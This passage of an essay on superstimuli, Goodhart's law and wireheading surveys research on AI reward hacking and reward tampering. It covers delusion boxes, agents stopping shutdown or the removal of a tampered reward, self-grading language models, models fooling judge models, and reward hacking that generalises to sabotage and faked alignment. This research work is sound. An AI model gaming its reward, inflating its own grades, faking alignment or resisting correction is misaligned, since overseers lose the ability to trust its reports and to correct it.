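The largest claims concern whole societies. Yudkowsky titled his essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, and *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* lists ultralow fertility among the consequences of mismatch, along with problems such as allergies and loneliness. One version of the claim is that games, pornography and feeds replace partners and children.

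Most of the decline in birth rates happened too early for television to have caused it. White American women, for whom the historical records are best, had about seven children each in 1800 and just over two in 1940, before television. The American rate then rose to about 3.7 in 1957, in the decade when television reached most homes. Falling child mortality, schooling, city life and contraception better explain the long decline.

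The recent fall in the American fertility rate, from about 2.1 births per woman in 2007 to 1.6 in 2023, fits the claim better because it happened while smartphones spread. *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (Kearney, Levine and Pardue, 2022) found that economic conditions and policy changes explained little of the decline, and suggested that young adults' priorities had shifted. Smartphones may have contributed, but these findings aren't evidence that they did.

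Media can affect fertility without being superstimuli. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared parts of Brazil that received a popular television network at different times, and found that women had fewer children once the network arrived. Most of the leading women in its soap operas had one child or none, and parents began naming babies after the characters, so viewers seem to have copied what they saw. Television had changed how many children they wanted, rather than distracting them from having children.

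*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* proposes that large populations, inequality and constant exposure to inflated signs of status make people feel that they face more competition, which would lead to status-seeking, hostility and withdrawal. South Korea fits this explanation, with fierce competition over schooling and a rate of 0.72 children per woman in 2023. But Finland, with low inequality and generous support for parents, had a rate of about 1.3, while Israel is more unequal and had a rate of nearly 3. Perceived competition might still matter, but researchers would have to measure it separately and show that it rises before births fall.

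In a smaller comparison within one people, the Turkana, Lea and colleagues found that wealthier herders had more surviving children than poorer ones, whereas wealthier city dwellers had fewer. They suggest that when children need an expensive upbringing to compete for jobs, wealth stops leading to larger families. This may be a mismatch in the genetic sense, but no superstimulus is needed to explain it, and the parents may be content.

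Low fertility could still cause serious trouble. Replacing a population takes about 2.1 children per woman. At 1.3, each generation is roughly 60 percent as large as the last. If that continued for three generations, the youngest would be about a quarter the size of the first. Fertility might not stay that low, since any inherited tendency to want children would become more common.

Tan (2026) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *The sterile society* that competition pushes systems to optimize proxies for their goals, that modern technology intensifies this, and that the result is a uniform, "sterile" world to which people are poorly suited. The examples range from pop culture and academia to urban design. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure how sterile a place is without looking at how its residents are doing, and then predict where residents will do worse.

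## Does every reward-driven learner face the same problem?

Mayflies seek polarized light rather than water, people seek sweetness rather than nourishment, and a chatbot trained on user ratings produces whatever earns a thumbs-up, whether or not it is helpful. These cases suggest a general problem for reward-driven learners, meaning any animal or machine whose behaviour is shaped by a reward signal. A reward that tracks something valuable in familiar conditions may stop tracking it in the unfamiliar conditions that a capable learner finds or creates.

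Some writers go further and argue that a capable enough learner will take control of the reward signal itself, as Olds's rats did when given a lever. Whether it does depends on how the learner works internally, and the fact that most people refuse heroin is some evidence against the claim.

### When more stops being better

Suppose, to take an invented formula, that the true value of eating a food depends on its sweetness s:

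value = s − s²/4

| Sweetness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |

If the sweetest fruit in the forest has s = 1, sweeter fruit is always better there. An animal that only seeks sweetness eats as well as one that knows the whole formula, so selection can't favour either. For the same reason, selection could not set an upper limit on the size of egg a bird prefers.

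The two animals behave differently only when food is sweeter than s = 2. Some exaggeration is good for both, since fruit bred to s = 2 is better than anything in the forest, and fruit at s = 3 is no worse than the best wild fruit. Beyond s = 4, the sweetness-seeker would be better off eating nothing, and at s = 5 the food's value is −1.25. A more intelligent sweetness-seeker reaches these harmful levels sooner, because refining sugar takes intelligence.

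The failure occurs only if the learner can reach options outside the old range, where value falls but the reward does not fall with it. Thirst avoids the problem because water becomes less rewarding as an animal drinks, at roughly the point where more would stop being useful. Few people therefore make themselves ill by drinking too much water.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

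David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, summarized in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The sweetness example is "extremal": optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. In the "regressional" kind, the proxy is merely imperfect, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the "causal" kind, changing the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when a manufacturer sweetens a drink artificially without adding calories. In the "adversarial" kind, another agent games the proxy, as a cuckoo chick does with its foster parents. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the extremal kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

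El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage done by optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy has very large errors. Suppose that one food in a thousand tastes extremely good for reasons unrelated to its value. An animal that picks the tastiest of 10 foods will choose such a food about 1 percent of the time, so taste guides it well. If it picks from 1,000 foods, it will do so 63 percent of the time, and from 10,000, nearly 100 percent.

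If the freak foods are of average value, the search was useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the freak foods are poisonous and the search was harmful. But if taste is never wrong by much, picking from 10,000 foods is still better than picking from 10. So Goodhart's law doesn't always hold, and a learner with a slightly inaccurate reward may do very well.

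### Why evolution would use proxies at all

An obvious remedy is to reward the thing that matters. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed why this can be a poor choice even when it is possible. They treat evolution as a search over reward functions, which are rules that assign a number to each situation. A learner with reward function r grows up in some environment and produces a life history h, and a fitness function F scores that history. The best reward function is then

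r* = the r with the highest average F(h) across environments

The learner never sees F and only learns to collect r.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised the animal's fitness and drinking did not, but it could not eat while thirsty. Reward functions based only on eating did worse than the best one, which also made thirst slightly unpleasant. Under that function, a hungry animal received −0.05 per step when thirsty and −0.01 when not. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the animal stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

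In another experiment, the animal had to open a box to get food and eat it immediately, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself, so the animal practised on empty boxes and fed efficiently as soon as food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity. A mismatch could easily arise, because if the food had never come, the same reward would have kept the animal opening empty boxes for life.

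A proxy therefore helps a learner that has only one lifetime to discover what feeds it. But selection may not produce the best proxy. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherited a parent's reward function with small mutations, and reproduced if they kept up their energy. They evolved rewards for food, as expected, but sometimes also evolved large rewards for moving, which can make an agent move too much to forage well.

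### Evolution and a single lifetime are different analogies

The simulated animals adapted at two levels. The search selected a reward function over many lives, and each animal learned during its own life where the food was. Arguments about AI often confuse these levels, although comparing AI training to evolution is different from comparing it to learning within a lifetime.

| | Evolution analogy | Lifetime analogy |
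|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Natural selection among genes | Reward signals in one brain |
| What it favours | Leaving descendants | Sweetness, warmth, approval and so on |
| What it produces | A reward system and ways of learning | Tastes, habits and goals |
| Usual example | People use contraception | People refuse heroin |

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes evolution from learning within a lifetime. He says evolution produced the brain's learning algorithms and reward functions, and learning within a lifetime builds human intelligence.

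Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2007 essay on superstimuli, and Nate Soares rely on the evolution analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, starts with squirrels, which bury nuts without planning to pass on their genes. A squirrel that did plan for this might do better, since real squirrels don't recover most of what they bury. But it would need to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could understand these things. The human taste for sugar arose in much the same way.

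Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, which trains an AI by making many small changes to a network, each intended to improve its score. They think this process will build in whatever drives most easily produce good behaviour in training. They argue that once the AI is powerful enough to have new options, those drives will lead it to pursue outcomes its designers never intended, with human extinction as a side effect.

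Flattery is one of their examples from current AI, but a simpler explanation fits at least as well. OpenAI used a faulty reward, thumbs-up ratings, and its model learned to earn them. The evolution analogy, by contrast, is about learners that end up pursuing something other than what training selected for.

Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution never trained a mind directly. It adjusts genes once a generation, while each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at a conservative two per second. Most of what a brain learns is lost at death. AI developers train the network itself, so Pope thinks the human case is no evidence about their networks. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. A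 language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest.

Other critics propose different comparisons. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* points out that training consistently shaped AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, towards winning, while evolution gave people a mixture of motives and never shaped them so directly towards having descendants. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues for the comparison in its title. Dog breeders know what they want and have produced many gentle dogs. But a gentle dog never gains options much wider than those its breeders tested it on, whereas a very powerful AI would.

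*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* defends the use of evolution, arguing that a case doesn't stop being evidence because we can explain it. That is right, but evolution is still only one case. It shows that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that want other things, but not how often this happens. Unlike natural selection, developers can also offer the learner food with s = 5 during training, in the sweetness example, and correct what it does, provided they think of it.

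### Taking control of the reward signal

Wireheading means acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The name comes from electrodes like those Olds used. *What is wireheading?* gives "reward tampering" as an overlapping term for what a machine might do.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run because it weighs every computable world consistent with its experience.

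One of these agents seeks reward, which arrives with its observations as a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to report 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, and not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

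P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two thirds sure it has one, while an agent that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 percent sure.

Giving the agent a different aim doesn't necessarily help. An agent with a goal also uses the box if its goal is defined by what it observes, because faking the right observations is quicker than producing them by acting in the world. An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to produce something easy to predict. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge makes no lasting use of the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

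Ring and Orseau compare the box to drug use, but note that their reward-seeker, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason. They then let the environment alter the agent's code and find that, under simplified conditions, the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A wireheading machine might therefore have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, unlike a person in a stupor.

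*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes how an agent might discover that it can control its own reward. Suppose that a screen displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with reward depending either on the number on the screen or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If its reward rises, it has reason to keep the paper there and to prevent anyone from removing it. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans ahead to maximize reward and loses little by running the test.

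An agent might avoid the trap if its aims were about the world instead of its observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) proposes defining those aims in terms of the agent's model of the world. Such an agent would judge a plan to use the delusion box by its effect on the world and find no benefit. The model has to be accurate, as Hibbard illustrates with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

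In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish changing the rule that computes reward from falsifying the information the rule receives. An agent that judges every plan by its current rule has no incentive to change the rule. It could still gain by falsifying the information, so falsification needs a separate remedy.

### Why most people refuse heroin

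People seem to be a counterexample to the wireheading argument. Most adults know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, and many could find some if they tried, yet few want to take it. They say addiction would interfere with things they care about. If human brains learn from reward, a reward-driven learner can foresee a huge reward and turn it down.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, offers an explanation of how this could happen. Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which train a network to act by adjusting it after the fact. In the simplest version,

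change in network = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Here, reward only scales the training update for actions the learner has already taken. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. The reward it could get by pressing its own reward button has no effect on its network until it presses the button. A robot clever enough to understand the button could also foresee that pressing it would change its aims, and that it would then stop picking up trash.

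Reward can still become a goal. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too. Turner expects such motives to be real but secondary, because training will usually have strengthened other aims first.

Turner also uses the evolution analogy, but for a different conclusion. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it, so selecting for reward need not produce machines that pursue reward. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. The heroin argument is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because a learner that ignores reward and pursues whatever used to bring it may be in the same position as the animal that seeks sweetness.

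### Planners, explorers and people who say yes

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" learners, which do not predict the consequences of their actions. A learner that plans can behave differently. Suppose a planner expects a reward of 0.5 a day at home forever, and multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every day of delay. Staying home is worth 50. If a drug worth 100 is 20 days' travel away, the trip is worth at least 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82, so the planner sets off even though it has never tried the drug. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's argument on similar grounds, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

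People can also plan, so they could seek out a drug like cocaine because they expect it to be rewarding. Byrnes explains why more of them don't. He argues that people can predict what a plan would lead to, but how much it appeals to them depends on learned associations, which direct experience changes far more than hearsay does. This would explain why people become addicted by using cocaine but not by reading about it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would cause intense feelings, imagining it leaves him more or less unmoved.

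Byrnes distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive (preferring more reward, other things being equal) and a strong one (being willing to do anything for it). He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one, because the brain has learned to value many things besides the feeling of reward. He expects the same of machines that learn the way brains do.

Secondhand information can also affect what people want. In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. On this view, reward is evidence about what is valuable, and people can revise how much they value something through reasoning as well as experience. But information can presumably make a drug more appealing too, and people do try heroin without ever having felt its effects.

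Learners that explore at random are more vulnerable than planners that rely on experience. If a learner takes a random action on 5 percent of its steps, and one of its ten possible actions is to use heroin, it has a 99 percent chance of using some within 1,000 steps. Mathematical proofs that simple learners end up with the best policy assume that they try everything repeatedly. Turner replies that no capable agent in the real world would explore like this, because trying everything would soon kill it. To prevent an AI from pressing its reward button early in training, Turner would keep the button out of reach until the AI could predict the effects, as parents keep cocaine out of a crib. So refusing the drug depends partly on parents, laws and warnings. Exploring may also be less dangerous for software, because a program that fails in a simulation can be restarted.

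Many people do say yes when circumstances change, as many American soldiers did in Vietnam. There is no reason to think they had been raised to value reward more than other young Americans did.

A more basic problem is that someone who cared only about reward might also refuse heroin. If a dose adds 10 units of reward today but subtracts 1 on each of the next 30 days, the total is −20. Ainslie (2024) argues that addictions are rewarded in the same way as adaptive choices and differ only in their time course. If so, we can't tell from a refusal of heroin whether a person loves their family or carefully adds up future pleasures. Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too simple to discover it or because they can see that it would defeat their goals. To tell whether people have goals other than reward, we need to know whether they would refuse a reward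 with no bad consequences later.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a reward in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine gives people any experiences they want, for life, while they float in a tank and believe the experiences are real. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and he took this as a sign that they care about more than how their lives feel.

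Most people refuse to enter the experience machine, at least in surveys. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 77 percent said they would not enter and 13 percent said they would. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) found that 84 percent of students refused. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people would plug in but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, so some of the resistance is evidently to the tank and the wires.

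In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students whether they would leave such a machine if they learned they had been in it all along. 46 percent chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87 percent when told they were really prisoners, and 50 percent when told they were really rich artists in Monaco.

These answers are a problem for Nozick, because people who valued reality above all should nearly always leave the machine. The answers fit Turner and Byrnes better. If reward attaches people to particular things, they should be reluctant to give up the life they know, whether or not it is in a machine. But a general dislike of change would produce the same answers.

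Turner admits that people also want pleasure itself. Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the enjoyment of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the enjoyment. These choices are all hypothetical, and respondents may doubt that the machine would work as promised. The woman with the thalamic electrode faced a choice closer to a real one, and her behavior conflicted with what she asked for.

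## What happens when artificial learners can exploit their own rewards?

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is only theoretical, but researchers have built simpler learners that can tamper with their rewards, and some agents have found exploits that nobody planned. Many of these systems did worse at their tasks as a result, though few behaved like Olds's rats.

### Noisy televisions and drugged snakes

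An agent that learns by trial and error makes little progress when rewards are rare, so designers often add a bonus for curiosity. One version rewards the agent for whatever it failed to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues gave such an agent a television showing random pictures and an action that changed the channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never ran out. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal.

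*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty due to ignorance, which shrinks with experience, and uncertainty due to randomness in the world, which doesn't. Suppose the television shows coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is always 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. An unexplored corridor may also produce an error of 0.25 at first, but the error falls towards zero as the agent learns what is there. In the long run, a bonus for prediction error therefore favours the coin tosses. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a shift towards rewarding what the agent is coming to understand. A bonus based on how much the error falls would give the agent nothing for watching the coin tosses.

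The problem can also arise by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes how Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon with a bonus for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but lingered in the first town, where animated flowers and water kept producing new screens. In most of the game, a new screen was a good sign of progress, but here the agent could earn the bonus without making any. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

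Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce something like addiction in agents playing Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Ordinary seeds gave 20 points and added one unit of length. A "drug" seed gave 1.5 times as many points but added four units in one version, gave six times as many but added eight in another, and did nothing in a third. The agents scored best when the drug did nothing. In the other two versions, they ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant.

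This is weak evidence of addiction. The drug made the snake longer, which made the game harder whatever the agent preferred. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour. On their board, it required (k − 1)/γ to exceed 60, where k is the drug's reward relative to a seed's and γ is the discount factor, but their strongest drug reached only 5.6. The drug was also an ordinary large reward that the agent could learn to expect, whereas the drug in Redish's model always registers as better than expected.

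### A need that the agent can reset

A curiosity bonus based on error has no upper limit. A reward based on needs seems safer because a need, once met, yields no more reward until it returns. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit prevents a learner from exploiting its reward.

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t paid 1 − 0.9t/640. The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little every step up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. Their combined strength, the drive, was

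D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

where each h is the size of one need. At every step the agent received the fall in D as a reward, or lost reward if D rose. At the start D was 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards from needs add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D at step T−1 − D at step T) = D₀ − D at step T

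because every term in between cancels. D cannot fall below zero, so an agent can never earn more than 0.75 this way, however often it presses. The limit also holds when later rewards count for less.

Using the reset action at the start of an episode gives the agent a reward of 0.75. After that, resetting only restores the reward the agent has lost. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, each one reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and D reaches 0.03. The agent has then lost 0.03 in reward, which the next reset returns.

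An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets at most 0.75 in total. One that presses once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps gets about 1.7 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task and found that, after discounting, the best solutions using the reset action always returned at least 1.46. An ideal learner would press once or twice and go on to solve the task. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, almost never learned to:

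| | Runs that solved DoorKey | Runs that solved a second task |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reset action | 71 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| With the reset action | 2 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

These agents failed because of how they learned, since solving the task would have given them more reward. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal reward-seeker would use its delusion box because nothing else yields as much reward, but these agents got less than half of the reward they could have obtained.

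The agents chose among seven actions almost at random rather than pressing the lever frantically. Random choice would make 14 percent of actions lever presses. The typical rate was 6 to 10 percent when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 percent when they grew faster. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and collects nearly all of the 0.75. Reaching the goal is then a rare event among many small rewards, and the learner fails to pick it out. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before losing it, so in the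 other 70 the reset action did not displace a learned skill.

Charging the agent for each press solved the problem, as these results for the slower-growing needs show:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of actions that were presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only three runs would succeed at a price of 0.1. Rats in Hursh and Natelson's experiment also cut back sharply on brain stimulation when it took more presses to get. The needs themselves were useful. Only 11 of 20 agents solved the task without them, while all 20 solved it with them, as long as there was no reset action.

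These results come from one learning method and two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep acting randomly, which could matter a great deal because the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. These limitations might affect the size of the failure, but not the proof that the reward is capped.

An agent trained to play Minecraft ran into a similar trap. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that put an item in the agent's inventory without the agent crafting it. The agent got the reward but couldn't use the item to make anything better, so it never learned the later steps. An agent first trained on the opening minutes of human games avoided the trap, and the researchers thought this was because it already knew how to craft properly. This fits Turner's advice to keep a reward button out of reach early in training.

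### Models that grade themselves

Unlike Metoyer's agents, a language model whose reward is its own grade can gain by neglecting its task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1 and received the grade as reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. If honest work earns r on average, a model in the first condition can gain an average of 1 − r more per answer by always giving itself a 1, however bad its answers are.

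When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but their quality stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward. Llama's self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so control of the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap.

The remaining 0.55 may reflect the outside measure rather than overconfidence. That measure counted the words a summary shared with a reference version, and a good summary may share few of them. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Mistral got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit its reward and still learn the task.

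### Fooling a judge

A separate judge removes the incentive to inflate one's own grade, but a learner can still exploit the judge's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple code as involving advanced skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

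Chatbot developers commonly use a reward model as the judge. This is a network trained to predict which replies people will prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training pushes too hard against one. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized replies to please an imitation, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many replies, the large model's score followed

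R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen replies had moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 1/4, this is the formula used earlier for the value of sweet food. Imitations that were larger or trained on more data delayed the decline.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. A coding model, for example, may find a way to pass its tests without solving the problem. Learning to do this can also affect a model's behavior beyond the original task. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack their rewards also became more willing to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims.

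When the researchers told the models that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour did not follow. MacDiarmid's team think that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, and that permission breaks the association. Similarly, because poker allows bluffing, people who bluff at it don't become more willing to lie to friends. The effect of exploiting the reward therefore depended on how the model interpreted the exploit, so it could not have been predicted from the reward's size.

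A model's internal state can also affect how often it reward hacks. Jhaveri and colleagues report that when Sofroniew and colleagues added a steering vector for desperation to a model in 2026, its rate of reward hacking rose from 5 to 70 percent, although its goals and situation stayed the same.

### Do models have superstimuli?

The overlap model predicts that an animal can respond more strongly to an invented stimulus than to anything it has experienced. Something similar happens in artificial networks. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026) traces the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial inputs.

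Suppose that a network judges a picture by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A colour picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose a model scores the picture by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Moving every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds only 0.0001 per number, but almost 20 in total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. Real networks do more than compute a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that many small changes accumulate in them in much the same way.

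A picture of a cat that a network mistakes for a dog is more like a superstimulus if the network responds to it more strongly than to any real dog, but the mistake alone doesn't make it one. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial inputs exploit patterns that people can't see but that help identify objects in ordinary pictures. If so, these patterns are cues in the same sense as sweetness, because they were reliable in the network's training pictures.

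### Images that models prefer to a cure for cancer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) used the same method to find out what language models prefer. It defines functional wellbeing as a model behaving as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two experiences they preferred and calculated a score for each experience from the answers.

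The Center for AI Safety then made "euphorics", inputs designed to score as high as possible. To make an image, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps, each time in the direction that raised the score. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75 and levelled off near 4.5. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the finished images still look like noise to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas and a woman holding a laughing baby. They also made written euphorics, one of which lists warm sunlight, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand.

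Models ranked the images above at least 97 percent of 644 written descriptions, including descriptions of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger. The researchers had optimized only for choices between pairs, but the models' ratings of their own state also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed.

The researchers also looked for signs of addiction. A model chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to appealing natural images, one to unappealing natural images, and one to images designed to score as low as possible. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

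Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, described this as "human-like levels of addiction", which greatly exaggerates the finding. The models gave up nothing by making this choice, and they had no other task to neglect. Picking the same flavour of ice cream on 82 visits out of 100 shows a preference, but we wouldn't call it compulsion. Some models were also more willing to carry out unsafe requests when the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward, but the difference was usually below 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. A better test would make the model give up something it values, or attach a penalty to the images, as Pascoli's team did when they gave mice shocks.

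Euphoric images do well on the test of strength because the models preferred them to natural images in direct comparisons, although the images were built to win such comparisons. Training, rather than natural selection, shaped this preference, presumably by teaching the models to favour descriptions of pleasant things. The case for calling the images superstimuli is weakest on harm, since they left the models' abilities intact.

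The images also had little effect on models other than the one they were made for. Two networks can reach similar preferences through quite different internal patterns, whereas candy appeals to most people because people inherit very similar taste receptors and brains.

### Why a preference is not proof of pleasure

A preference score records what a model chooses, and animals' choices are a better measure of wanting than of liking. The Center for AI Safety argues that the scores reflect something more general, because the models' self-reports and the tone of their writing also shifted.

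That is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause could be ordinary. A model that detects kittens and a laughing baby in an image might prefer that image, write cheerfully and report a good mood because people who write about such scenes tend to sound happy. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it was unclear whether a model expresses feelings or plays a character who has them. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, accepts that training may have taught models to sound pleased, but points to other behaviour that he thinks nobody trained them to show.

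A separate philosophical paper with the same title, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), shows that part of the disagreement is about what pleasure is. It argues that if sensory pleasure requires a particular felt quality, AI agents built on language models probably don't have sensory pleasure. But most philosophers of wellbeing prefer theories on which pleasure depends on a person's attitude to an experience, and it is less obvious that a language model could not have such an attitude. Experiments on preferences can't show which theory is right.

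In reply to Andy Han's online summary of a related study, another researcher argued that one can adjust a welfare measure until it suits a given model, or adjust a model until it satisfies a given measure. A version of this objection applies to euphorics, because the researchers chose a score and then searched for whatever maximized it.

### A model with its own lever

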